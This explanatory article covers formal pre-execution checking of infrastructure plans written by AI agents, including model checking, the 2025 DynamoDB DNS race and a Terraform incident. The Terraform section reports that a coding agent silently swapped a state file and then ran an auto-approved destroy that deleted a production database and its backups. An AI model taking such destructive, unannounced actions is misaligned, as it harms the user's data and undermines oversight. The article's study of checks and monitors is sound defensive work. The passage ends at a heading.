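# Formally checking AI-generated infrastructure plans before execution

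## What it means to check a plan before it runs

Formally checking an infrastructure plan means writing a mathematical description of the plan and the systems it will change, then having a program search that description for problems before any real command runs. Infrastructure means the servers, databases, networks and clusters of machines that other software depends on. A plan is the set of steps, with any branches and conditions, to be carried out on those live systems. For decades engineers wrote such plans as scripts and checklists. Now agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a command line or a cloud provider's interface, write and run them too.

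### From a request to a command

An engineer types a request, such as to replace a web server with a newer one. The language model produces text that includes a tool call, a structured request to run a particular command. A surrounding program runs the command and adds its output to the model's input, and the model then produces the next call. Some agents choose each call only after receiving the last result, while others write a full plan and then work through it. Terraform, a widely used tool that builds cloud resources from configuration files, can also print a preview of its changes for a person or an agent to approve.

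*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, defines an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from its set of tools, and sorts checks by whether they happen before, during or after execution. Checking afterwards means reading logs, which may help prevent future mistakes but does not restore a deleted database. During execution, a program called a runtime monitor can inspect each action just before it runs and block it. A monitor can check real values, such as the actual name of the server to be deleted. However, the review found that the guarantees from runtime monitoring covered only single steps or short stretches of a plan, so a monitor may miss a deletion that is harmless on its own but destructive because of an earlier step.

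A check before execution covers the whole plan before any changes are made, so a rejected plan leaves nothing to undo. It also requires a complete plan. An agent that chooses each call as it goes can be checked this way only if it is required to write out its plan first.

### A server replacement in 64 states

A plan might have three steps: start a new server, switch traffic (the users' requests) to it, and delete the old one. Four variables are enough to describe this plan.

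- The old server is up or gone.
- The new server is absent, starting, up or failed.
- Traffic goes to the old server or the new one.
- A step counter runs from 0 to 3 and records how far the plan has got.

A state assigns one value to each variable, so there are at most 2 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 64 states. The counter puts the actions in order. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) uses a variable called "stage" for the same purpose in its formal models, which language models generate from plain-language plans.

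A transition is a move from one state to the next. A formal model consists of a starting condition and a set of rules for which transitions can happen. Here the start is: old server up, new server absent, traffic on the old server, counter at 0. The rules are these:

- At 0, the new server goes from absent to starting, and the counter moves to 1.
- At 1, traffic moves to the new server, and the counter moves to 2.
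- At 2, the old server becomes gone, and the counter moves to 3.
- At any time, a server that is starting may become up, or may become failed.

The rule about starting servers describes the cloud and is not part of the plan. *Using SPIN*, the manual for a model checker described below, states that a formal model must include worst-case assumptions about the environment, and lists this as one of the essential differences between a formal model and a working program. Few people would write "the server might not start" into a deployment script, but in a formal model without that rule, servers always start.

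### Safety: where the traffic goes

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished two kinds of property that a program with several processes must have: safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. The most common safety property is the invariant, a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach. For the server replacement, a sensible invariant is that whichever server receives traffic is up.

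Engineers often write such properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about a sequence of states. G(p), or "always p", is true if p holds in every state from now on. F(p), or "eventually p", is true if p holds now or in some later state. *Model Checking*, the Turing Award lecture by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), gives the typical safety property as G(not bad) and the typical liveness property as F(goal). The invariant above becomes G(the server receiving traffic is up).

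A model checker is a program that tests such a property by exploring the reachable states. It applies every rule that fits the starting state, keeps each new state it finds, and repeats the process from those states until no new ones turn up. TLC, the model checker most engineers use with the language TLA+, does this as a brute-force breadth-first search, exploring every state one transition from the start, then every state two transitions away, and so on (Vanlightly, 2023, *A primer on formal verification and TLA+*). If a state breaks the invariant, the model checker prints a counterexample, which is the sequence of states that led there. For safety properties, TLC guarantees the shortest possible counterexample, according to *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* by Lamport, Matthews and colleagues.

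The search for the server plan is short enough to do on paper. Of the 64 states, 10 are reachable, and the counterexample takes two transitions. First the new server begins to start, then the plan switches traffic to it while it is still starting. Four of the 10 reachable states break the invariant. In the worst one, the old server is gone and the new one has failed, so no server can answer requests.

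### Liveness: plans that never end

The obvious repair is to let traffic move only when the new server is up. Six states are now reachable, and the invariant holds in all six. In one, however, the new server has failed, traffic is still on the old server, the counter is at 1, and no rule applies. The plan is left waiting for a server that will never come up, and whoever asked for the replacement may believe it is under way.

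No safety property about traffic will expose this, because a system that does nothing satisfies every such property, as Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020) points out. The missing requirement is F(counter = 3), which means that the plan eventually ends. The plan with a wait fails this requirement, while the original plan passes because it always reaches the end, though sometimes with no working server.

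Alpern and Schneider (1985) define the difference between the two kinds of property exactly in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (one that stops repeats its last state forever) and a property P as a set of such sequences.

- P is a safety property if every execution outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has at least one continuation that lies in P.

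Once traffic has gone to a dead server, nothing later can undo it, but a plan that has not finished might still finish. "The plan ends" counts as a liveness property even though the plan above is stuck, because the definition covers every conceivable sequence of states, including ones this plan could never produce. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property, in their sense, is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

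A safety counterexample is a finite list of states that ends with the damage. A liveness counterexample has to show that the goal is never reached, so the model checker returns a path ending in a loop, with the goal false in every state of the loop. For the stuck server plan, the loop is a single repeating state.

A deadlock is a state with no possible next transition. Freedom from deadlock is a safety property, and TLC tests for it during its ordinary search, so it would find the stuck plan even if nobody had written a liveness property, provided the formal model marks the intended end state as legitimate. But many scripts wait by polling. If the plan uses a loop that checks every ten seconds whether the server is up, it can always check again, so there is always a next transition and no deadlock. Only the liveness property would then reveal that the plan is still stuck.

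Checking liveness also requires assuming fairness, which means that a step that stays possible is eventually taken. The rules of a formal model state what may happen without requiring any of it, so on their own they permit an execution in which the new server stays in "starting" forever, or in which the program running the plan never takes its next step. F(counter = 3) then fails for every plan, so the failure doesn't help distinguish good plans from bad ones. With fairness, a starting server eventually comes up or fails, the program eventually acts, and the failed start remains as the real counterexample.

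Fairness is an assumption about the world, and it can be wrong because cloud operations sometimes hang. "Eventually" also puts no limit on the delay. A requirement that the replacement finish within ten minutes is a safety property, because it fails at a definite moment, and the formal model must represent time to check it. Lamport writes in *A High-Level View of TLA+* that engineers often do not bother with fairness conditions, and that errors in which a system does something wrong are in practice more numerous and harder to find than errors in which it fails to act. He and his colleagues wrote liveness properties into their specifications of computer hardware but did not check them.

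The server plan needs an abort branch for when the new server has failed. This branch removes the new server, leaves traffic where it is and sets the counter to 3. Reaching 3 therefore no longer means that the replacement happened, so the goal becomes F(finished or cleanly aborted). "Finished" means that the old server is gone and the new one is up and has the traffic. "Cleanly aborted" means that the counter is at 3, the old server is up and has the traffic, and the new one is absent. Without the counter in that definition, the starting state would count as a clean abort, and even the stuck plan would meet the goal. The revised plan has seven reachable states, and both properties hold.

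| Version of the plan | Reachable states | Traffic only goes to a server that is up | Plan eventually ends (with fairness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 10 | Fails after two transitions | Holds |
| Wait | 6 | Holds | Fails if the new server fails to start |
| Wait and abort branch | 7 | Holds | Holds, as "finished or cleanly aborted" |

### Two plans at once

A careful reader could find all the problems described so far without a model checker, but this is no longer true when something else is working on the same servers.

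Suppose a cleanup job also runs in three steps. It reads which server has the traffic, picks the other server, if there is one, as unused, and deletes the one it picked. If the new server starts promptly, the replacement takes three steps too. Each program's steps stay in order, but the two programs' steps can mix. Each possible combined order is called an interleaving, and there are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 of them.

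Eight of the 20 possible orderings are harmless. In two, the cleanup job deletes the new server before traffic has moved, and the replacement program waits forever. Its abort branch does not help because the deleted server never entered the "failed" state. In the other ten, the cleanup job reads that the old server has the traffic, and the replacement program then switches traffic to the new one. The cleanup job, relying on that outdated information, deletes the new server as unused, and both servers end up gone. Each program is correct when it runs alone. A race between automated plans also caused the October 2025 outage of Amazon's DynamoDB database service.

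Three programs of three steps each can interleave in 9!/(3! × 3! × 3!) = 1,680 orders, and four such programs can interleave in 369,600. Nobody reads all 1,680 orders, and a test run tries only one, usually without controlling which. Lamport's reason for wanting proofs was that the number of possible execution sequences makes exhaustive testing impossible.

A model checker has fewer cases to examine than these figures suggest, because different orders pass through the same states. Three programs with three steps each have four possible positions apiece, which gives 64 combinations of positions, compared with 1,680 orders. But the number of states can also grow quickly. Clarke and colleagues give the general rule that n processes with m states each may have mⁿ states together, and every additional yes-or-no variable can double the total. They call this growth, known as state explosion, the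 major problem in model checking. Replacing ten servers at once, each with its own four variables, could produce up to 64¹⁰ states, or about 10¹⁸. Even counting only the seven reachable states of the corrected plan for each server, there are 7¹⁰ combinations, or about 282 million.

A model checker can handle that last number. The largest search that Lamport and colleagues had seen TLC complete, on computers from about two decades ago, covered about 900 million distinct states. Symbolic model checkers avoid listing states one at a time by storing large sets of them in compressed form, and by 2009 refinements of that technique had handled designs with more than 10¹²⁰ states. Partial order reduction skips redundant orderings, such as the second ordering of two steps that give the same result either way.

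When a system has too many states to check, the easiest remedy is to check a smaller version, such as one with two servers instead of ten. This often works, but a smaller version can miss bugs. Lamport and colleagues found a bug in a multiprocessor's memory protocol by writing a proof by hand. The simplest scenario that produced it needed four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages. They believed that any instance large enough to contain the bug would have had too many states for a model checker to search.

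### The tools

Five tools recur in this field, and they differ mainly in what the user writes and how they search. TLA+ is a language for describing systems as states and transitions in ordinary mathematics, above the level of code, and TLC is its usual model checker. Alloy is a language based on relations between things. Its analyser looks for structures, up to a chosen size, that satisfy a set of constraints, and draws the counterexamples as diagrams. Spin, which Bell Labs began developing in 1980, checks multi-threaded software, usually through a formal model written in a C-like language called Promela. NuSMV is a symbolic model checker for finite-state systems that accepts properties in linear temporal logic (LTL) and computation tree logic (CTL). Dafny is a programming language with a verifier rather than a model checker. The programmer writes the specification alongside the code, and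 the verifier tries to prove that the code meets it.

CTL matters for infrastructure because it can express a natural requirement, "It is always possible to roll back." LTL cannot express this because the requirement is about what could happen, whether or not it ever does. Every version of the server plan fails it, because none of the rules brings the old server back once it is gone.

### What a passed check depends on

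When a model checker reports no violation, the result applies to the formal model. Whether it also holds for the live servers depends on three further conditions, which the search does not check.

The formal model has to match the plan. If the plan exists as prose or shell commands, someone has to translate it, and the translation can introduce errors. When an engineer wrote a TLA+ specification of the memory protocol for a new processor, Lamport and colleagues counted about 70 errors in it, not counting simple slips. Most came from translating the informal English description, and only five were errors in the design or implementation itself. Language models also make translation errors. Ramani and colleagues report that some of the formal models GPT-5 wrote for them passed the check without fully reflecting the intent of the original plan. On one benchmark cited in a review by Dantas and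 colleagues, between 24.8% and 34.2% of language-model translations into a standard planning language kept the meaning of the text. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they come from a single benchmark and Dantas and colleagues give most of their main findings their lowest grade of certainty. A translator who knows that any sensible plan waits for the new server may add the wait to the formal model when the agent left it out, so the check passes but the plan runs without the wait.

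The formal model also has to match the real world. The server example assumes that a server stays up once it has started and that a deletion always succeeds. It also treats each step as atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen partway through it. That choice can hide a bug completely. If the cleanup job's three steps are modeled as one atomic step, the 20 interleavings shrink to four, none of which sends traffic to a deleted server. The ten orders that destroy both servers are no longer in the formal model, but they can still happen in the cloud.

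Clarke and colleagues note that engineers can generate an exact formal model of a computer chip fairly directly from its design, but that this is much harder for software. Systems that check agents' plans usually rely on tool contracts, which state what must be true before a tool runs and what will be true afterwards. *Soteria* (2026), a framework that verifies an agent's plan before any tool runs and then monitors execution, lists as one of its limitations the assumption that these contracts describe the tools accurately.

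Finally, the properties have to express what people want. A plan would satisfy "finished or cleanly aborted" even if it started the new server, removed it and declared an abort every time. Ruling that out requires another property, that the plan aborts only after a failed start, and another variable to record whether a start has failed. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, observes that extra variables of this kind can turn any safety property into an invariant. Here, the extra variable raises the maximum number of states from 64 to 128.

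Some requirements cannot be expressed in the notation. TLA+, for example, cannot assert that 99% of executions end well. Readers also cannot tell from a list of properties what is missing from it. Software can test whether a set of requirements is consistent, but Clarke and colleagues found no agreement on what it would mean for the set to be complete, let alone how to make it so. In the server plan, for example, neither property mentions the old server's disk. If that disk holds the only copy of a customer database, the corrected plan deletes the database and still passes both checks.

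## The DynamoDB outage of October 2025: a race between automated plans

Late on October 19, 2025, a race between automated programs erased the internet addresses of DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database service, in Northern Virginia, the largest region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). For almost three hours, customers could not open new connections to the database there. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, and the main disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. *How AWS deals with a major outage* (Gergely, 2025) lists Amazon.com, Signal and Snapchat among the thousands of sites and apps that crashed or degraded.

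Conventional software, not a language model, produced the plans and carried them out. The outage is still a useful case for anyone who wants to check agents' plans, because checking each plan on its own would not have caught the fault. AWS reported that the fault lay in how several programs carried out the plans at once, not in what any one plan contained.

### The Planner and the three Enactors

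DNS, the domain name system, turns a name such as dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com into the IP address a computer needs to connect. In each region, DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers, which receive requests and pass them to servers. Its DNS records have to spread customers across these load balancers and change whenever capacity changes. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the service maintains hundreds of thousands of records and uses software to keep them up to date.

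A program called the DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, a file that lists which load balancers to use and how much traffic each should get. Unlike the server replacement plan, this file contains no steps. The steps are in a second program, the DNS Enactor, which reads the plan and changes the records in Route 53, Amazon's DNS service. Three Enactors run independently in separate groups of data centers, all doing the same work, so that updates continue if one of them fails. Each follows the same routine:

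1. Pick up the latest plan and check, once, that it is newer than the last plan applied.
2. Go through DynamoDB's endpoints (the names that customers connect to) and switch each one to the new plan, retrying wherever another Enactor is in the way.
3. Delete plans that are much older than the one just applied.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, described the switch in more detail in a December 2025 talk, which Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. An Enactor builds a complete new set of records for each plan and leaves the older sets in place. To switch plans, it redirects a top-level record, the alias, to the new set. Route 53 carries out the change as a transaction, so either all of it takes effect or none of it does. An Enactor must also hold a lock on an endpoint before changing it, which keeps the others out. But each lock covers only one endpoint, so other Enactors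 could act between one Enactor's age check and its last update. The team decided against locks that span endpoints because the system was already complex.

Shortly before 11:48 PM Pacific time, one Enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell further behind as it waited after each failure. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied one of the newest to every endpoint and started deleting old plans. At about the same moment, the delayed Enactor reached the main endpoint and switched it to its own, much older plan. It had checked the plan's age, but the result was no longer valid by then. The second Enactor then deleted that older plan because it was many generations out of date, which removed all of the endpoint's IP addresses.

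Howard said the team had known that an older plan could replace a newer one, but considered this harmless because the next update would correct it. They had not imagined a plan so old that the clean-up would delete it.

### The race in Spin

In *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, Younas (2025) rebuilt the race from AWS's summary within two weeks of the outage. The formal model has one Planner process, which sends plans through a queue to two Enactor processes. Four variables represent Route 53: the number of the active plan, the highest plan number applied so far, which plans no longer exist, and whether DNS works. The model has no locks and only one endpoint.

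Most of the behavior that matters comes from how the Enactor checks a plan's age. The Enactor copies the active plan's number, compares its own plan with the copy, and then makes its own plan active. Spin treats these as separate steps, so the other Enactor can act between them, and the copy can be out of date by the time the new plan becomes active.

Younas wrote two properties in LTL, both of the "always" kind:

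- G(if the active plan is older than the newest plan applied so far, DNS still works)
- G(the active plan still exists)

Spin found a violation of the "DNS still works" property after storing 23,201 states and making 34,440 transitions. That is a very small search, although it stopped at the first error, so the full number of reachable states may be larger. The counterexample runs as follows:

1. The slower Enactor holds plan 3, which has passed the age check.
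2. The faster Enactor applies plan 4 and begins to clean up. It deletes plans 1 and 2 but leaves plan 3, which is too recent.
3. The slower Enactor applies plan 3, which becomes the active plan.
4. The faster Enactor returns to its clean-up and deletes plan 3, and DNS stops working.

The property about the active plan, which Younas added after rereading AWS's summary, produced essentially the same sequence.

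Younas repaired the formal model by making the problematic statements atomic, which takes a keyword in Spin. Amazon's Enactors change many endpoints over a network, so the real system would need some mechanism to bind the steps together. Route 53's transactions might provide one. The lock already works by having every transaction start by deleting a lock record in its expected form, and the whole transaction fails if that record has changed. An Enactor could in principle use the same method to confirm that the active plan is still the one it compared its own plan with. AWS promised to fix the race and to add protections against applying incorrect plans.

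### A translation that hid the race

For *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, Demirbas (2025) asked ChatGPT to translate Younas's formal model into TLA+. The translation turned the Enactor's whole routine into a single atomic step, so the race could not occur. When Demirbas split the routine into three steps (receive a plan, apply it, clean up), the race appeared as a violation of the invariant NeverDeleteActive.

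The events in the counterexample occur in the order below. The plan numbers are illustrative, chosen on the assumption that the clean-up deletes any plan at least two versions older than the one just applied.

| Event | Active plan afterwards |
|---|---|
| Enactor 1 receives plan 1 and stalls | None |
| Enactor 2 receives plan 2, applies it and cleans up; plan 1 is recent enough to survive | 2 |
| Enactor 2 receives plan 3 and applies it | 3 |
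| Enactor 1 applies plan 1 | 1 |
| Enactor 2 cleans up and deletes plan 1 | 1, which no longer exists |

If the routine is atomic, Enactor 1 cannot stall between receiving plan 1 and applying it, and nothing can happen between Enactor 2's update and its clean-up. When an Enactor runs the clean-up, the active plan is therefore always the one it has just applied, and the clean-up deletes only older plans. The invariant holds no matter how many Enactors or plans the formal model contains, so a larger search would not have found a violation.

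Leaving behavior out of a translation is dangerous because the model checker then reports no violation, just as it would for a correct plan. Adding behavior that the real system lacks may cause a false alarm, but an engineer who reads the counterexample can trace it to the translation. Demirbas knew the bug existed and had a Spin version that already showed it, while someone checking a new plan has no known bug to look for and no earlier model to compare against.

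The mistranslation was also almost the same edit as Younas's repair, since both made the Enactor's steps atomic. The edit is correct only if engineers change the real Enactors to match, and the formal model can't show whether they have. One precaution is to check a statement that should fail, such as "no Enactor ever holds a plan that it has not yet applied." The model checker finds a counterexample almost at once in a faithful model, but the statement would have passed in ChatGPT's version, which would have warned the reader that the steps had merged. This is a single translation, so benchmarks of language models writing TLA+ are a better guide to how often they make mistakes.

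### Why the endpoint stayed down

Both reconstructions check whether the deletion can happen, but neither states a liveness property. The deletion alone does not explain why the endpoint had no addresses for more than two and a half hours. The Planner was designed to keep producing plans, and the next one should have restored the addresses. Howard said that without a further fault the team would have recovered from the event very quickly.

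AWS attributed the delay to an "inconsistent state" that stopped every Enactor from applying later plans. In Kazuya's transcript, Howard explains that each endpoint has an alias and a rollback record, which lets an operator return to the previous plan. Whenever an Enactor redirects the alias, the same transaction points the rollback record to the plan that was active until then. After the deletion, that plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle pointing the rollback record to nothing. Because the transaction had to succeed or fail as a whole, the Enactor could not apply the new plan either.

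Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that this fault, not the race, was the actual bug. By Amazon's account, deleting the active records by hand even once would have caused the same outage. The article also objects that Amazon never explained why a missing old plan would stop the code, since pointing the rollback record to a name that no longer exists should be harmless.

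Operators therefore had to intervene. By 12:38 AM, engineers had identified DNS as the source of the outage. Many of their repair tools depended on a working Enactor, and Gergely reports that the DynamoDB team had never had to overwrite these records by hand. At 1:15 AM, the engineers forced the correct addresses into an internal Amazon network, which restored several other services. By 2:25 AM, they had stopped the automation, deleted the broken alias and created a new one that pointed to a backup set of records.

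The missing requirement is that the endpoint always eventually resolves again, or G(F(the endpoint resolves)). "Resolves" means a DNS lookup returns at least one address. The property allows failures but requires each one to end. F(the endpoint resolves) would be too weak, because one successful lookup before the outage would satisfy it even if the outage never ended.

Checking this property requires fairness assumptions for the Planner and the Enactors, so that the Planner keeps producing plans and some Enactor keeps trying to apply them. The formal model should not include a similar assumption for the human operators, because if it assumes that someone eventually carries out a manual repair, the property holds and the check misses the fault that kept the endpoint down.

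The results below follow from reasoning through Amazon's account, with no manual repair in the formal model.

| What the formal model includes | No Enactor deletes the active plan | The endpoint always eventually resolves |
|---|---|---|
| The race, and Enactors that can replace a missing plan | Fails | Holds |
| The race, and Enactors that cannot replace a missing plan, as in October 2025 | Fails | Fails |
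| No race, and Enactors that cannot replace a missing plan | Holds | Holds |
| No race, Enactors that cannot replace a missing plan, and a person who may delete the active plan by mistake | Holds | Fails |

If an engineer repaired only the race, both checks would pass with the rollback fault still in the code. The fault shows up once the formal model allows the active plan to disappear for some other reason, and then only checking the liveness property reveals it. A deadlock test would not find it, because the Planner can always write another plan even when no Enactor can apply one.

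Adding the liveness property to Younas's Spin version would not have been enough. In that model, an Enactor can always apply a newer plan after the deletion, so the rollback fault is absent. The Planner also stops after a fixed number of plans. A race over the last few would leave DNS down permanently, and the property would fail for a reason unrelated to Amazon's system. Howard mentioned that the TLA+ specification Amazon wrote after the outage also uses a fixed queue of plans. This simplification does little harm when checking for a bad deletion, but a liveness check needs an unlimited supply of plans.

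EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual servers, also failed to recover when DynamoDB came back, which prolonged the outage. EC2 has to regularly renew a lease on each physical machine, and this requires DynamoDB. So many leases had expired that EC2's management software could not re-establish them before the attempts timed out, and each timeout added more work to the queue. AWS engineers had no established procedure for this, and at 4:14 AM they began limiting incoming work and restarting the management machines. "Every machine eventually gets a lease" is a liveness property too, but a formal model would have to represent the queue and the time limit to show that it can fail.

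### Would anyone have written the invariant beforehand?

Both reconstructions came after AWS had published the cause of the outage, and Younas acknowledges the benefit of hindsight. Reproducing a known bug does not show that a model checker would have prevented the outage.

Amazon had expertise in formal specification. In the TLA+ mailing list thread *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, Markus (2025) quotes a 2022 paper in which Amazon's engineers reported specifying DynamoDB's core replication protocol in TLA+, one of the company's many uses of the language. Howard said that the team had many formal models of other parts of DynamoDB but none of the DNS automation. In the same thread, Felipe Oliveira Carvalho suggested that this was because checking and then updating DNS records in separate steps had worked for so long that nobody expected trouble.

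Younas's property about an older plan replacing a newer one describes the incident itself, and few people would have thought of it before October 2025. NeverDeleteActive needs much less foresight, because anyone writing a program to delete old records could reasonably require it to leave alone the records in use. The engineers missed how late an Enactor could be, but a model checker tries every possible delay without anyone suggesting it. Gergely, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*, thought that one Enactor getting well ahead of the others was easy enough to forecast. Ordinary tests were unlikely to help, since Howard estimated that a unit test might run a million times without hitting the sequence.

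The harder objection is that a formal model written at design time would have missed the bug, as Surfing Complexity (2025) points out. After the outage, the team used Amazon Q, Amazon's language-model assistant, to help write a TLA+ specification from old design documents and code comments. The original design turned out to be correct, but the implementation had diverged from it in small details over time, and those changes had introduced the race. An agent's plan may exist for only a few minutes, which leaves it little time to drift, but a formal model of the services it acts on would go out of date, just as a model of the Enactors would have.

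Amazon's team then asked Amazon Q to compare the specification with the code running on the day of the outage. Some of the differences were deliberate simplifications, while others had led to the race. The engineers fixed the code and ran the comparison again before turning the automation back on, and the fix was in every region by October 28. Such a comparison is not exhaustive and can mislead. When the team used Amazon Q to analyze the logs, it picked out a failure that happened after the outage began and was an effect, not the cause.

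Engineers at other companies have checked DNS systems when changing them, which is when DynamoDB's race was introduced. *Using TLA⁺ at Work* (2023) describes how a Microsoft engineer working on the Azure cloud's DNS service in 2017 used TLA+ and found a bug in an optimization the engineer had tried to add. The bug took 12 steps to occur. Engineers at the internet company Cloudflare formally check the programs that decide which IP address a DNS query receives. They rerun the check on all of these programs whenever someone changes one, as Larisch, Ahmad and Fayed explain in *How we prevent conflicts in authoritative DNS configuration using formal verification*. The check takes the programs themselves as its input, so engineers do not have to keep a separate description of them up to date.

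## Terraform plans run by an agent: the DataTalks.Club deletion

Terraform can output its plan as structured data, so a program can check it without the translation step in which the DynamoDB race disappeared from ChatGPT's formal model. But Terraform bases the plan on its own record of what already exists, and that record can be wrong. On February 26, 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran Terraform with the wrong record and deleted the live systems behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community for people who work with data.

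### Configuration, state and plan

Engineers who use Terraform do not write steps. They write a configuration, a set of text files describing the resources that should exist, such as a network, a database and a load balancer. Terraform works out the steps by comparing the configuration with its state file, which records the real resource behind each name in the configuration. Three commands do most of the work:

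- `terraform plan` lists the changes that would bring the real resources into line with the configuration. It first looks up every resource in the state file to see whether it still exists, but it does not search the cloud for resources that the file leaves out.
- `terraform apply` makes the changes and records them in the state file. It is not atomic, so an interrupted apply leaves behind whatever it has already created.
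- `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file.

Apply and destroy normally show their plan and wait for someone to type "yes." An option called auto-approve skips the question.

Let C be the set of resources in the configuration, S the set in the state file, and L the set that is live in the cloud. An apply creates the resources in C − S (those in the configuration but not in the state file), deletes those in S − C, and updates those in both whose settings differ. A destroy deletes everything in S. Neither rule uses L, so Terraform acts correctly only if S matches the part of L that it should manage.

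### A missing state file, then an old one

Alexey Grigorev, the engineer using the agent, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published in the newsletter alexeyondata. He wanted to move the website of another project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. Terraform already managed the DataTalks.Club platform there, and he added the new site to the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code had advised him to keep the two separate.

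At about 10 PM, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply` without reviewing the plan himself. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. With S empty, C − S is the whole configuration, so Terraform began building the course platform a second time. He noticed the long list of new resources, asked the agent why there were so many, and canceled the apply, but Terraform had already created some of them.

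Grigorev told the agent to use the AWS command line to identify duplicate resources and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer, including the old state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which he did not notice. It then reported that it could not finish the job that way and would run `terraform destroy`, which it described as "cleaner and simpler." That looked logical to Grigorev, so he let it go ahead.

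The destroy command would have been reasonable with the state file that the agent had just replaced. That file should have listed only the resources Terraform had created that evening, so the command would have removed the duplicates and left production alone. The old file that replaced it listed the course platform but cannot have listed the duplicates, because it came from a computer that wasn't used to create them. The command therefore deleted the platform, which Grigorev wanted to keep, and would have left behind any duplicates that the agent had not already removed.

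By about 11 PM, the database, the network, the application's cluster and the load balancers were gone. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev looked for the snapshot AWS had taken at 2 AM that day. The event log listed it, but he could not open it. AWS support later confirmed that the deletion request had covered the snapshots too.

AWS support found one snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his own console. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, and the recovered course-answers table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had upgraded his support contract to get a faster response, and the upgrade added about 10% to his AWS bill.

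### Two rules, two plans

Terraform can save a plan to a file and convert it to JSON, a structured text format, with one entry for each resource. In a plan for the destroy, the entry for the database would look roughly like this, with an invented name and most fields left out:

```
{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.courses",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": { "actions": ["delete"] }
}
```

A policy check is a program that tests such entries against written rules. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source example, takes its rules in a language called Rego. Two rules matter here:

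- **Delete no production database.** No entry may have a database type, belong to production and include "delete" among its actions.
- **Create nothing that already exists.** No entry whose only action is "create" may describe a resource that is already in L.

Applied to Grigorev's account, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Plan on the new computer, with no state file | Destroy plan, with the old state file |
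|---|---|---|
| Delete no production database | Passes, because the plan only creates | Fails, which blocks the destroy |
| Create nothing that already exists | Fails, if the check has a list of live resources | Passes, because the plan only deletes |

The deletion rule has to look for "delete" anywhere in the list of actions. Terraform cannot make some changes in place, such as encrypting the storage of an existing database, so it replaces the resource, and the entry contains both "delete" and "create." The rule also has to identify which databases belong to production. If it relies on a label that someone forgot to add, it will allow the deletion. It is safer to block the deletion of every database except those on a short list of disposable ones.

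The rule could have stopped the destroy only if the agent had produced a plan and waited. Grigorev's timeline describes the destroy command as an auto-approve command, which leaves no pause for a check. The safer sequence is to save a destroy plan to a file, run the rules on it and then apply that same file. Terraform will not apply a saved plan if the state has changed since it made the plan. This prevents the kind of error that DynamoDB's Enactor made when it acted on an outdated check.

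The agent could also bypass Terraform. It had just been deleting resources through the AWS command line, and those deletions never appear in a Terraform plan. A policy check on plans is therefore reliable only if the agent has no credentials for deleting resources directly. A separate system that runs the check can hold those credentials instead.

Neither rule would have revealed the danger to the snapshots. AWS makes them automatically, so they are not resources in the Terraform configuration, and a destroy plan lists the database deletion but not its backups. Terraform's default setting deletes a database's automated backups along with it. A check can read that setting, but only if the rule's author knows what it does. This is an example of an inaccurate tool contract. If the contract for "delete database" left out the backups, a plan that destroys them would pass.

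### Where the live inventory comes from

The creation rule needs a list of live resources from AWS, not Terraform, to compare with the resources in the plan. AWS assigns a network's ID when it creates the network, so the planned copy has no ID to match. AWS also allows a second network with the same label and address range, although it rejects a second database with the same name in the same account and region. The check therefore has to match some resources by name and others by labels or settings, and either kind of match can be wrong.

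A cruder rule, which needs no inventory, would flag any plan that creates every resource from scratch for a project that has been running for years. Grigorev caught the first mistake this way, but only after the apply had begun. A program could have counted the plan's entries before the apply started.

The empty state file led Terraform to plan a second copy of the platform. It also let the plan pass the deletion rule, since Terraform never plans to delete something it has no record of. Errors in the state carry over to any check that uses it, including a model checker. If an engineer had used the empty file as the starting state of a formal model, the model would have contained no course platform, and the checker would have found no sequence of steps that damaged one.

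Comparing S with L before Terraform plans anything tests the state file itself. On the new computer, the whole course platform was live but missing from S, and so were any remaining duplicates just before the destroy. The comparison could therefore have raised an alarm both times, if every resource Terraform creates carries a label marking it as Terraform's. The inventory can go out of date too, so the comparison has to happen shortly before the apply.

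Grigorev moved the state file to S3, Amazon's file storage service, so that every computer uses the same copy, which prevents the first mistake. A destroy would still be unsafe, because the course platform and the new site shared one state file, and a destroy deletes every resource listed in it. Separate state files, which Claude Code's advice would probably have led to, would have left the course platform intact when the new site was destroyed. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself.

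### Kiro and PocketOS: was there a plan to check?

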